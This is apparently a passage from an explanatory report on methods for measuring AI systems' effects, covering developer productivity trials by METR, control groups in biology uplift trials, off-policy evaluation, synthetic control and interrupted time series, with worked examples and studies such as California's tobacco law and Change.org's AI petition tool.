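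Therabot's researchers could find people willing to wait. METR, the non-profit behind the time horizon, found it much harder to get software developers to work without AI, although its first attempt went well.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

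The order of these steps is important. Other studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, and AI can raise both without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code. METR's developers had defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it. The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Over 246 tasks averaging two hours each, S was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%, which shows that self-reported gains can be unreliable. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

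The raw gap was larger, at 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and METR's analysis adjusted for that. Screen recordings showed developers using AI in only three of the 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden. They also left AI unused in 16.4% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, so the 19% slowdown is the effect of allowing AI rather than of using it. If being allowed to use AI made no difference on the tasks where they didn't use it, AI slowed the rest by about 23%.

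Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. These included how well the developers knew their own code, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the tools, whose suggestions the developers accepted less than 44% of the time. These conditions don't apply to someone starting a small new program, and the tools are now far out of date. The result still deserves its fame, because if nobody had worked without AI, everyone involved would have gone on believing that the tools sped up the work.

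### The study that lost its control group

METR started a larger study in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, for $50 an hour. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

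METR (2026) published the estimates all the same:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and the estimates come from an unrepresentative set of tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One said that AI might finish such a task in two hours, compared with 20 by hand. Other developers declined to take part.

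Withholding these tasks can make a trial underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that take an hour each by hand, and that AI saves 10% on half of them and 50% on the other half. With AI, the work takes 45 + 25 = 70 hours, so the true saving is 30%. If developers withhold every task in the second half, the trial includes only the first 50 tasks, which take 45 hours instead of 50, and the estimated saving is 10%. A trial with a million tasks selected in the same way would have a very narrow confidence interval, but its estimate would still be 10%.

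In METR's study only some developers withheld tasks, which makes the bias smaller. If 40% of developers withhold every task of the second kind and the rest submit everything, the estimated saving in the same trial is 25%. But developers who refuse to join can widen the gap again. If they make up a fifth of all developers and AI saves them 60%, the average saving across all developers is 36%, while the trial's estimate is still 25%.

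Tasks that developers abandon after the coin toss are a more serious problem, because they make the two groups different. METR noticed that some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose half the tasks take one hour by hand and half take five, and AI halves both times. The average task then takes three hours without AI and one and a half with it. If developers give up every long task they would have to do by hand, the average without AI drops to one hour, and AI seems to make work take 50% longer even though it halves the time each task takes.

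METR judged that its estimates probably understate the speed-up. A reanalysis of its data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), weakly supports this. It found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can tell where AI helps most, it would probably have sped up the tasks they withheld even more. TFD also estimated a 25% speed-up for the developer who gained the most, but the highest of 57 results is probably partly due to luck.

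Other problems would have remained even if more developers had been willing to take part. Developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some chose different kinds of task because of AI, and some said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use it. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

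Higher pay and shorter experiments might bring some developers back. METR also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop developers from withholding individual tasks from the experiment, but even more of them would refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

### Keeping AI out of a biology laboratory

Trials in biology face a version of the same problem. Governments and AI companies want to know whether AI gives beginners skills that they could misuse. The usual method is a human uplift trial, which measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a definition that compares this access with "status quo tools" such as internet search. The control group should therefore have everything a beginner would ordinarily have, except AI.

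Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe one of the most careful attempts to keep such a group intact. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to the internet alone or the internet plus AI, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their main precautions were these:

- An independent statistician made the assignment with a public source of random numbers, so that nobody could influence it.
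- All participants took the same training in using AI before the assignment, and so differed afterwards only in access.
- The control group used the study's own laptops, on which the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The network blocked them too.
- Participants in the control group could read online forums but not post, and email and messaging were off limits.
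- The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the people who assessed the results did not know which group they came from.

In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, in at most a quarter of sessions. Such contamination shrinks the measured effect roughly in proportion to its extent. If 30% of a control group used AI as much as the treatment group did, an effect of 20 points would look like 14. Here the effect would shrink by little more than 1%, if the four told the truth and nobody else in the control group used AI.

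Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, relied more on trust. They told the control group to use a search setting without AI summaries and logged every use of AI on their own platform, but could not rule out its use elsewhere. They argue that most participants in the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were hourly staff with no bonus for good answers. That is plausible, but people without a bonus may also try less hard than someone with a real goal.

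"Without AI" means something different in each trial. METR let its developers use search engines, even ones that run partly on AI, while Hong and colleagues let their control group use search engines only with the AI summaries blocked. As search engines add more AI, researchers who want a control group to use the internet of a few years ago have to recreate it.

Help from people can also blur the comparison. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave five people internet access and another five internet access plus an AI model. When participants got stuck, an expert helped them continue. This showed how people coped with each stage, but it gave the control group a tutor that a beginner working alone would not have. The researchers also advise choosing a task that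 few people in the control group can finish, because if 90% of them succeed, AI can raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

### When the AI changes too

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 described nine kinds of problem, several of which hardly arise with drugs. People in the control group of a drug trial usually can't buy the new drug, but those in the control group of an AI trial may all have chatbots on their phones. A drug also stays the same during a trial, while an AI model may be updated. One interviewee noticed that a model had started to refuse requests it used to accept, although its name had not changed. If everyone in the trial gets the update at once, the comparison is still fair, but it no longer measures the effect of any one model.

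People's skill with AI also changes. One interviewee expected little uplift in someone who had never used AI and much more in the same person six months later. A trial of beginners may therefore be a poor predictor of uplift among next year's users, even if the model stays the same.

Some remedies are straightforward. Developers can give researchers access to a fixed version of a model for the length of the trial, and researchers can train everyone beforehand or record how much experience each person has. Paskov and colleagues also mention an amnesty, in which people in the control group can admit afterwards to using AI so that researchers can exclude their data. But if the most determined people are the ones who cheat, excluding them leaves a weaker control group and makes AI look better than it is. Hong and colleagues analysed their data with and without the four people who admitted to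 using AI, and their conclusions did not change.

Larger trials would help too. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. A typical trial would need about 70% more participants to meet this standard. METR's 19% slowdown, whose confidence interval starts at +2%, would not have met it.

When nobody will work without AI, researchers can compare a new model with an old one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everybody worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

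However, the comparison no longer measures the effect of having AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot can't show which figure is closer to the truth, and it covers only one task.

Such comparisons can hide a large change when they are repeated over several years. One of the practitioners called this the "boiling frog" problem. If each year's AI raises people's success rate by 5 percentage points over the previous year's, five annual trials will each show a small gain, but the total gain over people without AI will be 25 points. The choice of baseline also affects estimates of marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to that baseline.

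### Reusing old decisions

Sometimes past records already contain something close to a trial. Off-policy evaluation uses them to estimate how a new system would perform before anybody switches it on. It works if the old system chose between actions partly at random and kept a record of the probabilities. The evaluator gives more weight to decisions that the new system would make more often than the old one did:

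estimate = average of (outcome × new probability of the decision ÷ old probability of the decision)

Suppose the city's software decides whether staff phone or visit each person who writes in and may be in danger. The old version chose a visit 20% of the time and a call 80% of the time. In 1,000 cases, 160 of the 200 people staff visited and 480 of the 800 they phoned got help in time, or 64% overall. A new version would choose visits 60% of the time and calls 40%. Each logged visit gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each call a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimated share of people who would get help in time under the new version is (160 × 3 + 480 × 0.5)/1,000, or 72%.

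In real use, the probabilities differ from message to message, so the new version might favour visits for elderly writers and calls for everyone else. The method handles that without a theory of why visits help. But it assumes that staff could make three times as many visits as well as they made the original ones, and the old records can't show whether they could.

The estimate also becomes less precise as the two versions diverge. In the example, the uneven weights make the 1,000 cases about as informative as 500 unweighted ones. If the old version had chosen a visit only 1% of the time, each of its ten visits would get a weight of 60, and the 1,000 cases would be about as informative as 28 unweighted ones.

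If the old version never chose a visit, the formula divides by zero. More records from that version would not help, because they would contain no visits either. An evaluator could assume that visits work about as well as calls, but the answer would then come from that assumption rather than from the records.

The city's old 1% sample is useful here because staff picked messages at random, so every plea had the same small chance that somebody would act on it. If 14 of the 20 writers whose pleas they found got help in time, the city can estimate that acting on a plea succeeds 70% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48% to 85%. If staff had read only messages with certain key words, as they once did at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the records would contain no cases of anyone acting on a plea without those words, which is the kind of plea a new system is supposed to find.

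Systems that write free text nearly always have the same problem. An old chatbot has practically no chance of producing the new one's reply word for word, so there is almost never a matching decision to reweight. Where an AI system does work that nobody did before, there may be no old decisions at all.

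## Synthetic control, a comparison built from places without the system

An AI system often arrives in a whole city or country at once, without random assignment. An evaluator can still compare that place with others that don't have the system. The hard part is estimating how the place would have changed without it.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that every city in a country uses ambulance and social services records to count the people in danger who get help in time. In the city that gets a million messages a year, the count was 14 per 10,000 residents in the last year before the AI system and 18 in the first year with it. A neighbouring city without such a system went from 12 to 13. The city gained 4 and its neighbour gained 1, so the estimated effect is +3:

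effect = (city after − city before) − (neighbour after − neighbour before)

This calculation, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between two places, so it doesn't matter that the neighbour started 2 lower. But it relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both cities would have changed by the same amount without the system. If the city also opened an ambulance station that year, and the station alone added 2 to the count, the system's true effect is only +1.

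Evaluators can check whether outcomes in two places moved in parallel before the launch, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the system. Chowdhury's *Evaluating Generative AI Through Quasi-Experimental Design* suggests using the method on staged releases of AI features. But if a social media platform starts AI moderation in the regions where complaints are growing fastest, complaints there were already diverging from those in other regions.

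The choice of comparison can also decide the result. Suppose instead that the city's count went 10, 14, 18 before the launch and 22 after it. The city could be compared with a stagnant city that stayed at 10 throughout, or with a fast-improving city that went 10, 16, 22 and then 28. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of +4 against the stagnant city, −2 against the fast-improving one and +1 against the average of the two. None of these comparisons moved in parallel with the city. But a mix of one third of the stagnant city and two thirds of the fast-improving one goes 10, 14, 18 and then 22, exactly like the real city, which suggests that the system had no effect.

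### A weighted average of other cities

Synthetic control is a systematic way to find such a mix. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, set out the method roughly as follows:

1. List the places that could serve as comparisons, called the donor pool. Leave out any that adopted something similar or that the system itself may have affected.
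2. Give each donor a weight. No weight can be negative, and they must add up to one. Choose the weights so that the weighted average of the donors matches the treated place as closely as possible before the system arrived.
3. Apply the same weights to the donors' outcomes afterwards. The gap between the treated place and this weighted average is the estimated effect.

With the city's original figures and two donors, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 fit exactly:

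| People helped in time per 10,000 residents | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Donor A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Donor B | 14 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Synthetic city (2/3 A + 1/3 B) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

The real city has 18 and the synthetic one 15, so the estimated effect is again +3. Difference-in-differences gives the same estimate because all three cities happened to move in parallel.

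The rules about weights keep the synthetic city between its donors. If the city had started with 20, 22 and 24, no permitted weights could match it, because both donors were always lower. Weights of −1 for A and 2 for B would fit perfectly and predict 25 for the following year, but only by extrapolating beyond what either donor experienced. An ordinary regression can use negative weights like these without making it obvious. Abadie and colleagues advise against using a synthetic control when the permitted weights fit badly.

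Real applications match several characteristics as well as past outcomes. In Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, the weights w are those that minimise

Σₕ vₕ (Xₕ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼXₕⱼ)²

Here Xₕ₁ is characteristic h of the treated place, such as its share of residents over 80, and Xₕⱼ is the same characteristic of donor j. The numbers vₕ set how much each characteristic counts. One way to choose them is to split the years before the launch in two, fit weights to the earlier half with various values of v, and keep the values whose weights best predict the later half.

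Abadie and colleagues explain why a match in the past should hold in the future with a model of what each place's outcome would be without the system:

Yⱼₜ = δₜ + θₜZⱼ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

In the example, δₜ is anything that affects every city equally in year t. Zⱼ is a trait the evaluator has measured in city j, such as the age of its residents, and μⱼ is an unmeasured trait, such as how isolated they are. θₜ is how much the measured trait matters in year t, λₜ is how much the unmeasured one matters, and εⱼₜ is noise. Isolation may matter far more in a harsh winter than in a mild one. Difference-in-differences assumes that λₜ never changes, so an unmeasured trait always makes the same difference. Synthetic control lets λₜ vary, provided that the real and synthetic cities have the same μ. Nobody can check this directly, but if μ differed, the two cities' outcomes would drift apart as winters varied.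 A close match in outcomes over many years is therefore evidence that the unmeasured traits match too.

The method still assumes no interference between the treated place and its donors. Suppose the city's system also raised the count by 1 in both donor cities, perhaps because it forwards pleas from their residents. Without the system, the donors would have had 12 and 18 and the synthetic city 14, so the true effect would be +4 instead of +3. If the city had instead hired away the donors' social workers and so lowered the donors' counts, the estimate would be too high.

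Because the weights are public, someone who knows the places can often tell whether such an error makes the estimated effect too large or too small. In an earlier study of German reunification, Austria made up 42% of the synthetic West Germany. Abadie notes that if reunification diverted trade and investment from neighbours like Austria, the study underestimated reunification's cost to West Germany.

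### California's cigarettes

The 2010 paper tested the method on Proposition 99, a California law that raised the tax on cigarettes by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and paid for a campaign against smoking. No other state was an obvious match for California. In 1988 its residents bought about 90 packs each, while the average among the states available for comparison was 114, and smoking in California had for years been falling faster than in the rest of the country.

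Abadie and colleagues excluded Washington, D.C., and 11 states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own, which left 38 donor states. They weighted these to match California on cigarette prices, incomes, the share of young people, beer consumption and cigarette sales in three earlier years. The resulting synthetic California was 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut. The other 33 states got a weight of zero. Cigarette sales in synthetic California were about 92 packs per person in 1988 and had tracked sales in the real state closely since 1970.

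After 1988, cigarette sales in California fell below those in synthetic California. Over the next twelve years Californians bought on average almost 20 fewer packs each per year, a drop of about a quarter, and by 2000 the gap was 26 packs. An earlier regression study compared California with the rest of the country and estimated an effect of 14 packs by 1997, while the synthetic control estimate was 24. Part of the difference probably comes from states such as Massachusetts, which the earlier study kept in the comparison even though they had adopted programmes like California's.

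### Placebo tests

The usual margins of error don't apply to the gap of 26 packs, because Abadie and colleagues had sales figures for whole states and so had no sampling error to calculate. The uncertainty is about whether synthetic California matches what would have happened in California without the tobacco-control program.

Placebo tests applied the same method to states that had not passed the law. Each test treated one of the 38 donor states as if it had passed the law and built a synthetic version of it from the others. If the method often produces large gaps in such states, California's gap is weak evidence that the law had an effect.

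Some placebo gaps are large only because the match was bad from the start. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of any donor in every year before the law, so no average of other states could reproduce it. Abadie and colleagues therefore compare the errors after the launch with those before it:

ratio = average squared gap after ÷ average squared gap before

Suppose the city typically differs from its synthetic version by 0.5 before the launch and by 3 afterwards. Its ratio is 9/0.25, or 36. A donor city that differs by 2 before and 4 afterwards has a larger gap but a ratio of only 16/4, or 4, because its synthetic version fitted poorly before the launch. California's ratio was about 130, and none of the 38 donors had one as high.

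The p-value is the share of all the places, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated place's. California ranked first of 39, so its p-value is 1/39, or 0.026. With J donors, the smallest possible value is 1/(J + 1):

| Donors | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 38 | 0.026 |
| 199 | 0.005 |

With two donors, the city cannot get a p-value below 0.33, however large its system's effect. It would need 19 donors to reach the usual 0.05. Adding poor matches to reach 19 would be a mistake, because their placebo gaps would be uninformative and the fitting procedure might give some of them weight.

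These p-values also differ somewhat from those of a randomised trial, because no lottery decided which place got the system. A city may buy one because its services are in trouble or because it has an energetic mayor, and either could affect the outcome. The placebo test then shows only how unusual the city's gap is compared with gaps in places that didn't get the system.

### AI writing help on Change.org

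In 2023 the petition site Change.org launched an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from October 2, but Australians didn't get it until late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses the eleven weeks in between to study the tool's effects. Its main method is difference-in-differences with Australia as the only comparison, and it uses synthetic control as a check.

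They compared those weeks with the 65 weeks before Change.org began testing the tool and left out the six months of testing, when an unknown share of users had access. Before the tool, petitions in Australia had followed trends similar to those in the other three countries.

The tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, or 49%, and raised its reading level by about one and a half school grades. It also made petitions more alike, raising their average similarity by 23%. In a separate comparison, independent raters found petitions written with access to the tool more persuasive and better written than those written without it.

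Petitions did no better, although an evaluator who looked only at the quality of the writing would have called the tool a success. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3), which is consistent with some harm, no effect or a small benefit. The interval may be too narrow, because four countries are too few to estimate reliably how much countries differ by chance.

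These figures measure the effect of having access to the tool. Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI generated a little over half of the petitions written with access. If the tool affected only those petitions, its effect on them was up to twice as large, but even doubling the upper limit gives a gain of less than 3 points.

The synthetic control check added New Zealand and India, which also got the tool late. Neither country's trends were similar enough for the main analysis, but synthetic control only needs the weighted average of the donors to fit. As in the main analysis, petitions became longer and more complex than in the synthetic version, and fewer of them attracted a comment or ten signatures. This makes it less likely that something peculiar to Australia explains the result. The check can't add much statistical evidence, because with three donors no placebo test could give a p-value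 below 0.25.

Corpus and colleagues also followed people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who had access to the tool only for their second petition, the odds of getting a comment were 25% lower the second time. The odds also fell by about 17% among people who had access for neither petition, so the 25% fall probably overstates any harm from the tool. Perhaps people are more likely to write again after an unusually successful first petition, which the second then fails to match. Difference-in-differences, which compares the two groups' changes, leaves a fall of only about 9%, with wide uncertainty.

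It is still unclear why better writing didn't help. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may lack local detail, that readers may distrust text that sounds like AI, or that people who put less work into a petition do less to promote it. The last explanation is plausible because most petitions depend on their creators to share them, but the study had no data on sharing.

### When a good fit misleads

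By December 2025, researchers had used synthetic control more than 5,000 times. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) argues that many of them trust it too much. Pickett, Hill and Cowan simulated data based on employment figures from around the time Alaska began paying residents an annual dividend, and set the true effect themselves. They tested how close various methods came to that effect in eight scenarios, with 1,000 datasets for each.

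Technical choices matter more than some people assume. The most popular software package has different default settings in the programming languages R and Stata, and the Stata default gave clearly larger errors in several scenarios. Even the choice of which redundant category to leave out can change the result. Suppose the city wants to match its donors on the shares of residents who are young, middle-aged and old. The three shares add up to 100%, so analysts usually drop one. Which one they drop doesn't affect the predictions of an ordinary regression, but it can change the weights in a synthetic control. In the simulations, standard synthetic control estimates varied across such choices by between 5% and 55% of the outcome's standard deviation.

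Many researchers also believe that they can ignore characteristics such as age and income once past outcomes match. Pickett and colleagues found mixed results from including relevant characteristics, but the improvements tended to be large and any harm small.

A close fit before the launch can arise by chance, so it doesn't prove that the estimate is good. Suppose the city would normally have a count of 14 per 10,000 people and every possible donor would normally have 12, with random ups and downs. If the city has only one year of records, it can easily find donors that happened to reach 14 that year and so fit perfectly. The next year those donors fall back to 12 on average, and the system appears to help 2 more people per 10,000 even if it does nothing. Abadie gives the same warning and adds that a larger donor pool makes such accidental matches easier to find when records are short.

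Pickett and colleagues ranked nine methods in each simulation by how well they fitted the past and by how accurate they were. The method with the best fit was most often the most accurate, but its third most common accuracy rank was last. The figures might differ outside this Alaskan setting, but picking whichever method fits best is risky.

Abadie recommends two better checks. The first is to backdate the launch by pretending that the system arrived a year early, choosing weights from years 1 and 2 alone, and seeing whether they predict year 3. In the example they do, since the weights are still 2/3 and 1/3 and the synthetic city has 14. The second is to leave out one donor at a time. Without donor A, the synthetic city is simply donor B, which has 19 after the launch, so the estimated effect changes from +3 to −1. The −1 isn't credible, because donor B was also 4 too high in every earlier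 year. But the check shows that the +3 depends heavily on donor A, and that the city should look for more donors like it.

Newer versions of the method try to correct an imperfect fit. Augmented synthetic control adds a prediction from a regression:

corrected estimate = synthetic outcome + (prediction for the city − weighted average of predictions for the donors)

Suppose the real city had 14 in the last year before the launch, and the best weights give the synthetic city 13.5 for that year and 15 for the year after. If the regression shows that a difference of 0.5 usually persists, the synthetic city's corrected figure for the year after is 15.5, and the estimated effect falls from +3 to +2.5. In simulations by Pickett and colleagues, the corrected version was generally more accurate than the standard one, and they prefer a form of it that matches the other characteristics exactly.

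The correction can push the estimate outside the range of the donors. For example, if the outcome were the share of people who get help in time and the best donors were near 100%, the corrected figure could exceed 100%. Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Synthetic Control Method*, avoid this by using the regression's errors to adjust the weights themselves, which stay positive and add up to one. They report more accurate estimates than with existing methods. Neither version works for a city that has no reasonable donors, though, because a correction then relies almost entirely on the regression.

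### Choosing where to launch first

An evaluator who gets involved before the launch can use synthetic control to choose which places get the system first, which is better than searching for donors afterwards. In *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*, Alberto Abadie and Jinglong Zhao look for a small group of places to treat and another group to leave alone, and weight each group so that it resembles the whole population before the launch.

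Suppose a government wants to try the message-reading system in two of six cities, whose counts of people helped in time are 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. It could start with the cities at 8 and 18 and use those at 12 and 14 as the comparison, since both pairs average 13, the same as all six cities. A lottery might instead pick the cities at 16 and 18, which average 17. No weighted average of the other four could match that, because the highest of them is 14. A lottery among hundreds of cities would be unlikely to produce such a mismatch, but with six the risk is real. A proper design would also match the cities on trends and other characteristics, not just on a single year's count.

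In the lecture *Synthetic Controls*, Abadie (2021) mentions fairness and interference as reasons to treat whole places instead of individuals. But a government that chooses the cities itself loses the protection of a true lottery, because officials might know something about those cities that the records don't show. Fixing the selection rule in advance reduces that risk.

The government can also publish the weights before the system goes live, because calculating them requires no data from after the launch. Publishing them early takes almost no effort and prevents anyone from later trying different donors until the system looks good. Abadie compares this to registering the analysis plan of a randomised trial.

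### Where the method breaks down for AI

Synthetic control suited California's tobacco law because the law applied in one state, stayed largely the same for years, and affected cigarette sales, which tax offices had recorded since 1970. Conditions are seldom this good for studying AI systems.

Companies can release an AI product everywhere on the same day, which leaves no untreated places, but an evaluator can sometimes use donors other than places. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines what happened after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against sexual deepfakes in April 2025 and a leading deepfake site closed within a week. Both events could affect users anywhere, so the study compared deepfake sections on three other websites with a weighted average of sections for other pornography on the same sites.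 Deepfake activity rose above that average, which suggests that many users moved to other sites instead of stopping.

Donors on the same website are convenient but hard to keep separate. If people who came from the closed site also posted in the other sections, the synthetic version rose too, and the estimated increase is too small. On one of the websites, deepfake activity had already risen before the two events. Users may have anticipated them, or the comparison may have stopped working. When evaluators suspect anticipation, Abadie advises them to date the launch earlier in the analysis. If they are wrong, the earlier date does no harm, because the method estimates a separate effect for each period and the estimates for the added early periods will be near zero.

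A more common problem is that donors adopt other AI tools. Suppose donor A bought a rival message-reading system, which accounts for 1.5 of its 13. Without any AI, donor A would have had 11.5 and the synthetic city 14, so the effect of the city's system would have been +4. The +3 is the effect relative to a blend of a rival product and no product, which nobody was considering as an alternative. Dropping donor A would leave only donor B, which doesn't match the city. Abadie and colleagues could remove 11 states and still have 38, but an evaluator of AI may run out of donors much sooner.

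Evaluators may not know which donors to drop, because staff can use a chatbot without telling anybody. The petition study had this problem too, because Australians could paste in text from ChatGPT while they waited for Change.org's own tool. Corpus and colleagues found similar levels of AI use in Australia and the other countries before the tool's release, so the comparison was probably fair. But it measures only what the built-in tool added for people who already had access to chatbots, not AI's overall effect on petitions.

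Records are often short as well. A city that began counting three years ago has only three yearly figures, which many combinations of donors could match by accident. Splitting them into 36 monthly figures helps less than the larger number suggests, because monthly counts are noisier. If about 1,000 people get help in time each year, chance alone typically moves the yearly count by 3%, but a monthly count of about 83 by 11%. Monthly figures can still reveal seasonal patterns, such as a winter peak that one donor shares with the city and another doesn't.

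An AI system may also be the first thing to measure the outcome. The number of urgent pleas the city finds rose from 20 a year to 1,800 when the system arrived, but mainly because the city now looks for them, and donor cities that read no messages have no comparable figure. The example therefore uses ambulance and social services records, which every city has from before the launch. These records miss people who never called anyone, so they can understate the system's effect. The city and its donors could also keep their old messages and later run the same system on all of them. That would give a consistent count of pleas for every year, but it wouldn't show how many people got help.

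Finally, the system itself may change. Suppose the city's estimated effect is +3 in the first year and +1 in the second. An update may have made the model worse, staff may have stopped trusting its alerts, or the donors may have improved for unrelated reasons. If the drop begins in the week of an update and no donor shows anything unusual, the update is the likely cause, but evaluators can make that connection only if they have a log of the system's versions. Change.org briefly switched its tool to a different language model in mid-2024, and the length of petitions dipped noticeably. By then Australians had the tool too, so researchers could no longer use Australia to estimate how petitions would have fared without it.

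## Estimating an effect when everyone already has the system

Once a whole company or profession has adopted an AI system, there may be nobody left to compare its users with. An evaluator can then compare people's work with the system to their own work before they adopted it, or on days when it is down. If neither comparison is possible, the evaluator can ask people how they would manage without the system.

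### Extending the old trend

In an interrupted time series, the evaluator fits a line to the outcome before the launch, extends it, and measures how far later outcomes depart from it:

Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + error

Yₜ is the outcome in period t, and T is the first period with the system. Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The trend before T has level a and slope b. At T, the level changes by c and the slope changes by d.

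In the city that gets a million messages a year, the number of people in danger who got help in time rose from 10 to 12 to 14 per 10,000 residents in the three years before the AI system. Suppose it was 18 in the first year with the system and 21 in the second. Had the old trend continued, it would have been 16 and 18, so the gaps are 2 and 3. The level has risen by 2 (c) and the slope by 1 (d).

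The synthetic control put the first year's effect at 3, because progress in the donor cities slowed that year. An interrupted time series uses no other cities, so it can't detect such a slowdown. It assumes the old trend would have continued, and its estimate includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a new ambulance station.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the old trend. Suppose the count had been growing by 20% a year, from 10 to 12 to 14.4, and would have reached 17.3 without the system. A straight line through the first three years predicts only 16.5, so a useless system would appear to add about 0.75. More years of data from before the system would help reveal the curve. The city could also check an outcome that the system shouldn't affect, such as how many road accident victims get help in time. If that number jumps in the same year, something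 other than the system has probably improved.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, faces the same difficulty with AI progress itself. The group fitted separate trends to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to other models. On three measures combined, the best fit was a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. But other steepening curves fitted individual measures well, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers changed their training methods and started using more computing power to produce answers in the same few months, so the timing can't show which change mattered.

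### When the system goes down

An outage or a ban briefly creates the missing comparison group. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries, who still had access.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) uses the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the country's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks. Some of the fall may therefore be time they spent setting up those tools, and some of the recovery may have happened because they were using ChatGPT again.

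Their later paper on the same ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and reported different results. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Results from such a short interruption evidently depend a lot on which people researchers include and what they measure.

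Losing a tool also differs from never having had it. Suppose 70% of the city's writers in danger get help in time with the system, and 40% did under the old arrangement, when staff read a random 1% of messages. If the system fails for a week, the share drops to 30%, because the staff who used to read the sample have moved to other jobs and writers who trust the system no longer also phone. Comparing the outage with normal service suggests an effect of 40 percentage points, but the effect compared with never having had the system is 30. The city also gets only about 38 urgent pleas in a week, so the 30% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

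Outages can also make a system look less useful than it is. If the city's system comes back after a day and works through the backlog, most people who wrote to it get help only slightly late. A programmer whose AI assistant fails for an afternoon can answer email and write the code the next day. A longer outage would show more of the system's effect, but it would also give people time to relearn old skills or find another tool.

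### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

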